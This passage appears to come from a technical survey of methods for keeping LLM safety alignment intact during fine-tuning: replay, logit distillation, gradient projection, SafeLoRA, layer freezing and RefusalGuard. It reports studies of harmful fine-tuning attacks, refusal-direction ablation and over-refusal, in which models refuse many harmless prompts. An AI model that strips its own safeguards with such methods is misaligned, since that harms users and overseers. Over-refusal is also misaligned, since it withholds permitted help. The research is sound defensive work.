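*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of supervised mixing, used models that had no safety training to forget. The researchers took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, rephrased them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on the mix. When trained on Alpaca alone, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its answers much less harmful, with no clear loss on general benchmarks. But with 2,000, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of a set of harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

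Logit distillation comes from continual learning. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues trained image classifiers on several tasks in sequence. They stored a random sample of earlier images along with the network's logits for each one, which are the raw scores it gives every possible answer before turning them into probabilities. For an image labeled as a 2, the logits also record that it looks a little like a 3. Because they saved logits throughout training, some came from moments when the network was badly biased toward earlier tasks, so they proposed a second version that trains on the correct labels as well as the logits.

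### The combined loss

For a language model, that second version becomes

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + β E_B[−log π_θ(y|x)] + α E_B[‖z_θ(x, y) − z_safe(x, y)‖²].

Here B is the buffer, x is a stored prompt and y is its written answer. The β term is supervised replay, which makes the written answer more probable. The α term is logit distillation, which increases the loss as the fine-tuned model's next-token scores diverge from the aligned model's at each token of the written answer. The developer computes the aligned model's scores, z_safe, once before fine-tuning.

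A simplified case shows how the terms differ. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and let d be the gap between the two logits, so that it refuses with probability σ(d). On some stored prompt the aligned model refuses half the time, which means its gap is 0. Distillation alone is satisfied at d = 0 and leaves the model complying half the time. Supervised replay alone keeps pushing d upward, though ever more weakly. With both terms, d settles where

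2αd = β(1 − σ(d)).

The model refuses 56% of the time if α = β = 1 (d ≈ 0.22) and 94% of the time if α is only 0.01 (d ≈ 2.8). How much the combination improves on the aligned model therefore depends on the relative strength of the terms.

### Separating the two signals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the two terms separately in October 2026, switching each on and off across four training conditions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. They added the same 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000. Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers, all from the public WildJailbreak dataset. They kept only prompts that the aligned model already handled correctly.

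The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The researchers measured over-refusal on 500 especially difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench ("hard") and on 250 easier ones from XSTest.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal, hard | Mistral over-refusal, XSTest | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal, hard | Llama over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
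| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Logit distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Supervised replay almost eliminated harmful answers from Mistral, but the model then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. Distillation kept Mistral close to its original behavior, which was not very safe. Distillation also preserved Llama's low attack success rate, along with a strong tendency to over-refuse that plain fine-tuning had largely removed. Whether a developer should preserve the aligned model's behavior depends on how good that behavior was.

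The models still learned their tasks. Mistral's code completion score rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions, so a developer who looked only at task scores would miss the over-refusal. The replay runs had slightly more training steps than plain fine-tuning, but a control with matching batches and both replay terms switched off changed the average ASR by no more than 3.3 points. In a smaller check on Gemma 2 9B, with one task order, plain fine-tuning raised the ASR from 2.1% to 15.4%, while the ASR ended at 1.2% with supervised replay and 2.1% with distillation.

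Ruellan and Benavides-Prado emphasize that the effects of supervised replay and distillation are not additive. On Mistral, supervised replay lowered ASR by 68.6 points when used alone but by only 39.6 points when added to distillation. Distillation had already brought ASR down to 46.7%, so replay could not have lowered it by more than 46.7 points. That limit accounts for at least 21.9 points of the 29.0-point difference on Mistral, and the corresponding limit accounts for nearly all of the difference on Llama. The over-refusal results are more informative, since adding distillation to supervised replay lowered XSTest over-refusal from 28.0% to 17.3% on Mistral and from 24.9% to 10.5% on Llama.

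On Mistral, the combined method still ended much closer to supervised replay than to distillation, although both coefficients were 1. This may be because the researchers averaged the squared error over the scores for the whole vocabulary. Most of those tens of thousands of scores are barely related to refusing, so a large change in a few of them adds little to the average, as with the small α in the simplified case.

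Across six task orders, the final attack success rate (ASR) after plain fine-tuning ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. It was highest when science questions came last. Llama's ASR was only 10.4% after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% at the end of sequences that finished with them. With both replay terms, the final ASR fell to between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama.

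In one Mistral sequence, training on code as the last task lowered the attack success rate from 72.9% to 57.9%. Simple forgetting does not predict this drop, because code examples contain nothing that restores refusals. The drop might be a side effect of how a model answers ordinary requests just after training on code.

### How much this supports forgetting

Plain fine-tuning raised Mistral's attack success rate by 17.5 points over the aligned model. Supervised replay ended 68.6 points below plain fine-tuning, so at most 17.5 of those points can count as preventing a loss. The other 51.1 are safety that the aligned model did not have. Bianchi and colleagues' models had no refusals to lose, so any safety they gained was new.

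Supervised replay could work under either the forgetting or the learned-compliance explanation, since training on written refusals would also counteract a learned habit of complying. Alssum and colleagues found that a form of replay also works when some of the fine-tuning data are harmful. The success of supervised replay is therefore only weak evidence for forgetting.

Distillation gives somewhat better evidence for forgetting. As the forgetting explanation predicts, it produced a model with task scores as high as plain fine-tuning's and an ASR close to the aligned model's on requests outside the buffer. But a model that learned to comply could also have learned from the 500 safety examples to comply only on the user's tasks. The result shows that a model can perform the new tasks and still refuse as before, which is also consistent with a moderate version of the learned-compliance explanation.

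Distillation made Mistral a little safer than the aligned model, with an ASR of 46.7% against 52.1%. Every harmful prompt in the buffer was one that Mistral had already refused, so matching the stored scores may have made it refuse slightly more often on other prompts too. Over-refusal on the hard prompts rose by a similar amount, 5.1 points.

Distillation looks far more protective when the aligned model is safer. Alssum and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones, then used that model as the source of the stored scores. After fine-tuning on clean math data, the ASR was 0.5% with distillation, compared with 66.0% without a defense, and math accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22%. Refresh Learning, a supervised form of replay that briefly unlearns each batch before learning it, reached an ASR of 0.2%. The two kinds of replay were almost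 equally effective with this safer source, so the large gap on Mistral reflects the aligned model's weaknesses more than a general weakness of distillation.

The source of the replayed answers also matters. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model generate safety prompts and answer them, then used the results for supervised replay at a tenth of the training data. A separate classifier marked the unsafe answers. Without replay, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers 6.28% of the time on average after fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks. Replaying its own answers unchanged lowered the rate to 5.91%, and discarding the unsafe ones lowered it to 4.99%. Rewriting the unsafe answers as refusals and using these for about half of the replayed data lowered it to 0.58%.

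Training a model on its own answers uses the same loss as supervised replay, but the target is mostly what the model would have done anyway, as in distillation. Most of the benefit came from the answers that someone had corrected. This independently supports distinguishing between retaining behavior and teaching it, although the distinction depends as much on whether the answers are old or new as on which loss term is used. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment complicates this distinction, because their supervised replay worked very well using only harmful prompts that the aligned model already refused. However, the refusals they trained on came from a dataset and may have been more categorical than the models' own. Fang and colleagues measured unsafe answers and task accuracy, so their low figure could also partly reflect over-refusal.

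### A safer model with a different refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also examined how the models represented refusals internally. They took the average activations for 112 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for 112 harmless ones. The difference is a refusal direction, which earlier research had linked to whether a model refuses. Cosine similarity measures how far fine-tuning rotates this direction, with 1 meaning no rotation.

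On Mistral, the similarity to the aligned model's direction was 0.976 after distillation and 0.718 after supervised replay, even though supervised replay gave a much lower attack success rate. Distillation also preserved the direction better on Llama (0.995 against 0.827). On Mistral, plain fine-tuning rotated the direction almost as much as supervised replay did, to 0.737, but left the model far less safe. A developer therefore cannot tell from the amount of rotation whether a model has become safer or more dangerous.

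The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction r, scaled to length 1, from its activations x:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx).

In the distilled Llama model, 71% of refusals on 60 other harmful prompts disappeared, about the same as the 69% in the aligned model. In the Llama model trained with supervised replay, only 6% disappeared. The difference between distillation and replay was smaller for Mistral, at 32% and 19%.

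This fits the idea that supervised replay builds a new way of refusing instead of preserving the old one, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers examined only one layer per model and the old mechanism might have moved to another layer. It is still a problem for defenses that hold the refusal direction in place, such as Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard, because a model can evidently refuse very reliably without that direction. Preserving the direction may still be a good way to keep old refusals.

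### The comparison with SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA, tested in the same study on the models from plain fine-tuning, projects selected weight updates onto a subspace meant to represent alignment. At a threshold of 0.5, it lowered Llama's average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the original 5.8%, while over-refusal on the hard prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's ASR was 72.4%, slightly higher than with no defense.

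The threshold determines which updates SafeLoRA projects. In a separate run on one Mistral sequence, raising it to 1.0, so that every update was projected, lowered the ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%. The aligned model had started at 52.1%, so SafeLoRA returned Mistral to roughly its original level of safety, much as distillation did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeLoRA because the researchers did not tune the threshold for each model. They also did not measure how well the projected models performed their tasks, and projecting every update could have removed much of what the models had learned.

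### Which safety examples to store

Replay does not seem to need many examples. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with partly harmful data, reducing the replay buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success rate under distillation only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

The mix of examples has a larger effect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared their buffer, which was 70% harmful requests, with one split evenly between harmful and harmless requests. They used both replay terms and tested two task orders on Mistral. With the even split, over-refusal on the hard prompts fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while the ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Storing more harmless requests can evidently reduce over-refusal, with some loss of safety, but Mistral still refused about half of the hard prompts.

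The wording of the prompts also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse questions, such as how to break into a house, still complied more often with instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house, than models trained to refuse instructions. This is a mild form of the split between stored prompts and the user's prompts in the one-coordinate example. The conditional misalignment described by Dubiński and colleagues is a more serious form.

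Replaying safety examples can make a model less safe if the answers in them are poor. When Fang and colleagues replayed examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, Llama 3's share of unsafe answers rose to 31.60%, five times the share without replay. Replaying Aegis, another public dataset, lowered Llama 3's share to 3.62% but made OLMo 2, which was already very safe, somewhat less safe. Supervised replay trains the model to imitate the written answers, good or bad, so a developer has to check them.

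Replaying more safety examples does not always make a model safer. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on math problems, raising the replayed share from 10% to 30% increased unsafe answers on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data add noise. Alternatively, the corrected refusals may have run out, since fewer than a tenth of the generated answers were unsafe, and the model's own answers made up the rest.

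### Choosing among the user's examples

A developer without safety data can instead try to remove the user's examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do this by measuring the size of the gradient that each example produces,

G_i = ‖∇_θ L(x_i, y_i; θ)‖.

For each batch, the algorithm first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%. It computes G_i for the rest and finds the median. It then trains only on the examples closest to that median, by default a fifth of the original batch. This increases computation by about 51%.

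Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in sequence and averaged the ASR over the stages. Selection lowered the average from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1, and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3. Choosing examples at random lowered it to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so training on fewer examples probably explains part of the improvement. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients lowered it further, to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but also reduced task scores by about one to two points.

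The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short. In a sample from Dolly, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and many were classification tasks. An aligned model tends to write at length, so it gives a one- or two-word answer a low probability, which produces a large gradient. Bach and colleagues argue that such examples move the model back toward its state before alignment. After training on them, Llama was closer to the pretrained model (a KL divergence of 0.51, compared with 0.68 after training on the middle group) and farther from the aligned one (0.14, compared with 0.06).

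This is a version of the forgetting explanation, and the method doesn't require describing any harm. But one of the paper's controls, gradient clipping, complicates that explanation. Clipping shrinks any update above a set size, and it lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only to 31.2%. It should have done much better if update size were the whole problem. The short examples may also weaken safety by teaching the model to answer immediately in a few words, which leaves little room for a refusal.

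Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, select examples by the direction of their gradients instead of the size. They compute a compressed gradient for each training example and compare it with the gradients of known unsafe answers. An example scores high if training on it would move the model in a similar direction to training on unsafe answers. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 training examples, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string to a harmful request, by up to 22%. This filtering also worked better than having a language model judge the text of each example. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems, which a content filter would have no reason to flag.

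The method is a defense against learned harm because it needs examples of unsafe answers, even though it performs the same operation as Bach and colleagues' filter. Unlike an ordinary content filter, it can also remove examples from clean data. Its success suggests that some harmless-looking examples push a model toward unsafe answers, as the learned-compliance explanation holds. But the gradient alone cannot show whether an example teaches compliance or merely weakens refusals, because either effect would make unsafe answers more probable and could produce the same high score.

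## Projecting gradients and freezing safety-related weights

A penalty discourages harmful changes, but they can still occur if they improve the fit to the training data enough to outweigh it. Several other defenses try to prevent certain changes altogether. Gradient projection blocks them at each training step, SafeLoRA removes them from the finished update, and freezing keeps chosen weights from changing at all.

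### Removing the part of a step that harms safety

Gradient projection uses stored safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. At each step, the algorithm computes two gradients: g_user for the loss on the user's data and g_safe for the loss on the stored examples. Training moves the weights by −ηg_user, so for a small step the safety loss changes by about −η(g_user·g_safe). If the dot product is positive or zero, the step does no immediate harm and the algorithm leaves it alone. If the dot product is negative, the algorithm subtracts the opposing component:

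g′_user = g_user − [(g_user·g_safe)/‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

If g_user = (1, −1) and g_safe = (0, 1), their dot product is −1, so an ordinary step would raise the safety loss by η. Subtracting −1 × (0, 1) from g_user leaves (1, 0). A step along (1, 0) doesn't change the safety loss and still lowers the user's loss, by η instead of 2η. Continual-learning researchers call this rule A-GEM.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection for the opposite purpose, to protect a model's general abilities from safety training. They compute one gradient for each ability and turn these into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. They then replace each safety gradient g with g − U(Uᵀg). Among all update directions that leave the protected losses unchanged to first order, this one lowers the safety-training loss fastest. This holds only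 near the weights where the gradients were computed, so they recompute U periodically.

### Gradient surgery

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, combine projection with a step that actively improves safety. After correcting the user's gradient, they add the safety gradient:

g_final = g′_user + ρg_safe,

with ρ = 1 by default. In the example this gives (1, 1). A small step along it lowers the safety loss and leaves the user's loss unchanged. Simply adding the two original gradients would give (1, 0), which lowers the user's loss but not the safety loss. The difference grows as the user's data become more harmful. If g_user were (1, −3), the simple sum would be (1, −2) and would raise the safety loss. Surgery would still give (1, 1) and lower the safety loss, but now at the expense of the user's loss.

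Yi and colleagues define the safety loss as the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models on stored safety prompts, so SafeGrad is partly a form of distillation. The two models are identical at the first step, so this loss has zero gradient and the method has nothing to project until the model has drifted a little.

SafeGrad was tested on Gemma 3 4B, using 1,000 examples of a movie-review classification task, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Without a defense, the model gave unsafe answers to between 34.9% and 54.1% of harmful test prompts. With 100 safety examples mixed into the data, the rate was 3.1% at the lowest harmful share and 37.5% at the highest. With SafeGrad and the same number of safety examples, it stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, and classification accuracy was about half a point lower than without a defense. SafeGrad used almost four times as much computing (memory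 multiplied by time) as plain fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the projection. SafeGrad takes a safety step with every batch, which is more safety training than mixing 100 examples into 1,000, and none of these comparisons includes the safety step without the projection. The choice of safety loss clearly mattered. With only ten stored examples, the KL version gave unsafe answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for a version trained on written refusals.

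Yi and colleagues also measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. It was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. The average gradient on clean data therefore has no opposing component to remove. If clean data still damages safety, the projection can do little to prevent it, and any protection must come mainly from the added safety step. Even when all the data is harmful, a projection at the average cosine removes a component only 16% as long as the gradient.

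Gradients can conflict at individual steps even when the average is near zero. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflicts in a large fraction of steps and resolves each one by choosing at random which gradient to correct, so that it doesn't always sacrifice the same goal. Correcting the safety gradient gives up some protection. In the first example, it changes (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Adding the user's gradient gives (1.5, −0.5), and a step along that sum raises the safety loss.

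### SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA corrects the update once, after training has finished, and needs no safety examples. For each layer, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

The unaligned model is usually the published base model, from before its developer trained it to hold conversations. They then project the fine-tuning update ΔW onto the directions that V spans, using the matrix

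C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If the cosine similarity between a layer's update ΔW and its projection CΔW is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Suppose the update is (0.6, 0.8) and V spans only the first axis. The projection is then (0.6, 0), and the similarity is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the original update, while a threshold of 0.7 replaces it with the projection.

SafeLoRA does nearly the reverse of gradient projection, which discards movement against the safety gradient. It keeps movement along the alignment directions and discards the rest, because Hsu and colleagues suspect that updates pointing away from those directions cause the safety loss. However, the formula ignores sign. An update equal to −V would turn the aligned layer back into the unaligned one, but it lies entirely within the directions SafeLoRA keeps, so its similarity is 1 and it passes unchanged. Fine-tuning is unlikely to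 produce exactly this update, but a model that loses safety by drifting back toward its base version would move partly in this direction.

If V is square and invertible, C is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which rescales each direction of the update according to how much alignment changed the weights in that direction. V also includes everything else the model learned between base model and assistant, such as following instructions and keeping a conversational tone, so it is a rather imprecise representation of safety.

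The method can work well, lowering the ASR of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca from 86.7% to 6.7%. But the best threshold depends on the model. Hsu and colleagues got a good balance by projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and 35% in Llama 3, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) searched thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 when applying SafeLoRA to four model families. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results on Mistral also depended heavily on the threshold.

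### Freezing layers and holding activations in place

A developer freezes a weight by setting its gradient to zero during fine-tuning. The difficulty is choosing which weights to freeze. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) identified a small block of adjacent layers in the middle of a model that is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Freezing them was meant to preserve safety when a model is fine-tuned on ordinary data or on data that plants a hidden trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the search to individual neurons and found that those consistently important for handling harmful requests make up less than 1% of all parameters.

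RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, protects activations instead. It freezes the whole model and trains small added modules that edit the activations at selected layers. Beforehand, the developer finds a few directions in the aligned model's activations that mediate refusal and collects them in a matrix B. If a module changes an activation by δ, the training loss includes

λ‖BBᵀδ‖²,

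which penalizes only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. This is a penalty and can therefore be outbid, but it leaves all other directions free.

Gradient projection, SafeLoRA, freezing and RefusalGuard all depend on the assumption that safety occupies identifiable directions that the user's task doesn't need. Some evidence supports this. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that refusal training with LoRA puts safety into a small set of directions largely perpendicular to the model's existing transformations. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* likewise holds that a few essential components are enough to establish a model's safety guardrails.

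If safety depends on only a small set of directions in weight space, it is puzzling that fine-tuning on clean data damages it. A random change to n weights puts, on average, a share d/n of its squared length into any given set of d directions. With 1,000 safety directions and 7 billion weights, that share is about one part in seven million, so training on unrelated data should barely affect safety.

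### The theory of alignment collapse

Springer and colleagues proposed an answer in February 2026. They define safety-sensitive directions as those in which the Fisher matrix for safety prompts is largest, and they distinguish two cases.

In the first case, the user's gradient already points partly in a sensitive direction. The weights move in that direction from the start of training, by an amount proportional to the training time t. Safety loss grows with the square of this movement, so it grows as t².

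In the second case, the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions, but later ones do not. A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Let the safety loss be (λ/2)y², so that only y matters for safety, and let the user's loss be

−x − cxy.

Training starts at x = y = 0, where the user's gradient is (−1, 0) and has no component along y. Training therefore increases x. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the user's loss, at a rate of cx. Early in training x ≈ t and y ≈ ct²/2, so the safety loss is about

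(λ/2)(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof assumes that safety is concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, that the first gradient of the user's loss nearly avoids them, and that the curvature of that loss bends the training path toward them. Under these conditions, a model can look safe early in training and then deteriorate quickly.

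The measured cosine of 0.02 on clean data fits the second case. So does Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted least with safety still did considerable damage.

### Why fixed projections might fail

Springer and colleagues argue that their theory explains why projections fail even on harmless data. The two-weight example does not show this, because a developer who removed the y component from every step would keep y at 0 and prevent all the damage. The argument also depends on the sensitive directions turning during training, the same effect that makes EWC's estimates outdated.

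Suppose the safety loss is (λ/2)(y − bx²/2)², so the safe path is the curve y = bx²/2. At the start, y is still the only sensitive direction, and if the developer fixes the projection here, it holds y at 0. But the user's task keeps increasing x, and with x = t the safety loss is λb²t⁴/8. The damage again grows with the fourth power of time, even though the projection works as the developer intended.

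A fixed projection can fail in the way Springer and colleagues describe, but their main theorem doesn't prove that it will, because the theorem covers training without any projection and its proof treats the turning of the sensitive directions as a minor correction. Their criticism also applies less to methods that update the protected directions during training. Yi and colleagues recompute the safety gradient at every step, and Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that keep tracking the sensitive directions.

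The theory assumes smooth losses, infinitely small training steps and an aligned model that already answers every safety prompt exactly as its developers want. Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions would be enough. The fourth-power law holds only early in training, while the weights are still close to the aligned model's.

Their main experiments tested parts of the theory but not the fourth-power curve itself. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers and confirmed that a few directions account for most of the curvature. Their score for predicting damage did not clearly track harm under LoRA. They found that it would take too much computation to calculate how strongly the user's loss bends the path, which is the theory's distinctive quantity.

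They also describe the damage as unavoidable, but some of their own results contradict this. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or 100 math problems. Training on the same math problems raised a small Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.63. The theory may well describe what happens when clean data do harm, but the harm evidently depends a great deal on the model.

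### What happens when safety layers are frozen

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether finding the layers that matter for refusal is enough to defend them. They fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful examples each. They then copied the aligned model's activations into the damaged one, one layer at a time, and noted the depth at which this began to restore refusals. They froze every layer up to about that depth and repeated the harmful training on the layers above.

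Freezing layers did not preserve refusals when models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before the attack and at most 1% afterward, even with 18 of its 32 layers frozen. Across all six models, the refusal rate after the attack was at most 3% with freezing. Lee and colleagues also froze the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published for four other models. Refusal rates fell to between 0% and 19%, no better overall than with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere.

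The damage had moved to different layers. In Llama, the depth at which aligned activations restored refusal went from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained only the lowest four layers, and refusal still fell to 32% or less in every model. Training can evidently switch off refusals in many places in a network.

Refusal rates slightly understate the benefit of freezing. A separate safety classifier judged 89% to 95% of OLMo 2 13B's answers unsafe without freezing and 23% to 63% with it. Many of the answers it did not judge unsafe repeated the request and then described it as illegal or unethical, without a recognizable refusal phrase. In Llama, freezing barely changed the share of unsafe answers.

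Freezing worked much better against a few harmful examples. After fine-tuning on five, the frozen Llama model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 5% without freezing and 16% to 24% when the researchers froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. When harmful examples made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%.

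This pattern is hard to explain by simple forgetting. If the harmful examples had only disturbed the weights that carried refusals, protecting those weights should have preserved the refusals. The loss on harmful data rewards compliance regardless of which weights produce it, so with enough examples, training produced compliance by changing the weights that weren't frozen. The result is much weaker evidence about clean data, which may not reward compliance, so freezing could still be a reasonable defense there.

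Lee and colleagues also found that base models with no alignment training separated harmful from harmless prompts internally almost as well as their aligned versions did. The base models scored 0.91 to 0.94 and the aligned versions 0.95 to 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a problem for how researchers locate safety, because a layer that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt is not necessarily one where alignment training stored the decision to refuse.

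They reached a similar conclusion about repairs to the finished weights. A SafeLoRA-style projection restored refusals better than shrinking the update by the same amount, but only against ordinary harmful fine-tuning. It did no better than shrinking against attackers who had adapted their training to evade such repairs.

### Preserving the geometry of refusal

RefusalGuard's results look much stronger. Asif and Amiri trained several models on ten harmful examples and tested them on three collections of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 69% to 75% with ordinary LoRA and 2% or less with RefusalGuard. However, its accuracy on math problems was lower with RefusalGuard, at 67% compared with 76% under LoRA.

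The drawback was smaller on clean data. The table gives percentages for the same Llama model, including the range of ASR across the three collections.

| Clean training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 34.0–39.0 | 3.5–5.0 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Medical questions | 33.0–38.0 | 4.0–5.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

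LoRA is not an ideal baseline, because it changes weights while RefusalGuard only edits activations. Asif and Amiri therefore varied the penalty on their own method in a separate test. The penalty accounts for much of the method's safety benefit. Without it, the attack success rate was 41% and the utility score was 0.781. With λ = 0.1, they fell to 12% and 0.772, and with λ = 0.5, to 7% and 0.749.

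After fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples, the RefusalGuard version of Llama refused more than 98% of requests in every collection, yet between 21% and 33% of its answers received the worst harmfulness rating or close to it. Either the judge rated many refusals as harmful, or some answers counted as refusals went on to help with the harmful request. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the very low ASRs on harmful data deserve some caution.

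Asif and Amiri argue against generic forgetting based on how ten harmful examples affect an unprotected model. They would expect catastrophic forgetting to cause a severe collapse of earlier abilities, but the damage they measured was specific to refusal. As harmful fine-tuning continued, harmful prompts activated the original refusal directions about a third less strongly. The share of each activation change that lay along those directions rose from 12% to 46%, and the ASR rose from 7% to 41%.

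These shares are large for such a small refusal region. Asif and Amiri used four directions in one of their analyses, and in a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, a random change would have only about 3% of its length along any four given directions. Harmful training therefore seems to act on refusal directly, as the learned-compliance explanation predicts. It is still unclear whether training on clean data does the same.

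It's also unclear how well RefusalGuard would work against more than ten harmful examples. In Lee and colleagues' tests, freezing layers still protected the same Llama model at ten examples but failed at 25. RefusalGuard leaves most activation directions free, so a longer attack might teach the model to comply through those. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's comparison of replay methods also showed that preserving the refusal direction isn't a reliable sign of safety.

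### When the data teach harm

On poisoned data, gradient projection removes the gradient component that teaches the harmful behavior, provided the stored safety prompts reveal it. A short calculation shows how much this condition matters.

Let v be the gradient of the safety loss on the kind of request that the harmful data concern, and s the gradient on the stored safety prompts, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine is c = v·s, and we assume it isn't negative. If a share p of the data teaches the model to comply with such requests, and these examples push directly against safety, they contribute −pv to the user's gradient. Suppose the rest of the data pushes neither way. Projection then turns −pv into

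−p(v − cs).

A step of size η along this gradient raises the safety loss on the requests in question by

ηp(1 − c²),

compared with ηp without a defense. Projection thus removes a share c² of the damage. If the stored prompts represent the harm perfectly, c is 1 and nothing remains, however large p is. This is an advantage over a penalty, which the data can outbid once p is high enough. But at c = 0.5 projection removes only a quarter of the damage, and at c = 0 it removes nothing. SafeGrad's extra safety step also helps in proportion to c, so it has the same blind spot.

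The extreme case is the earlier example in which a model behaves one way on prompts like the user's (s_u) and another way on prompts like the stored ones (s_r). The user's gradient lies entirely along s_u and the safety gradient entirely along s_r, so their dot product is zero at every step. The algorithm therefore never detects a conflict, even as s_u rises to 1.

Yi and colleagues' experiments were close to the most favorable case. They took the harmful training examples and the stored safety examples from the same dataset and tested on prompts from a closely related one. The steady 3% to 4% rate of unsafe answers is therefore evidence of how well the method works when the developer already knows roughly what kind of harm to expect.

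Projection can also remove too much. A company that trains a model to answer blunt questions about computer security or drug doses may need some of the same changes that would make the model comply with harmful requests. Because the algorithm relies only on the conflict between the gradients, it would subtract the useful changes along with the dangerous ones.

The least favorable case is a dataset that contains no harmful requests, such as one that pairs ordinary medical questions with bad advice. Stored refusals of requests for weapons or fraud may have little to do with what the model learns from this data, so c could be close to zero. A projection based on those refusals would then barely change what the model learns.

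## Screening training data for new identities and personas

A developer can screen the user's data for harmful examples instead of relying on stored refusals, then remove those examples before training or reduce their influence during it. This can work only if the damage comes from particular examples that teach the model a disposition, and if those examples can be detected, for instance by their wording or their effect on the model's activations.

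When the data are harmful, there is good evidence that models do learn a disposition. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers that were either unsafe or sycophantic. They then measured how often each model behaved the same way on the training topic (p_in) and on a topic it had not trained on (p_out). For each pair of topics, the rates approximately followed

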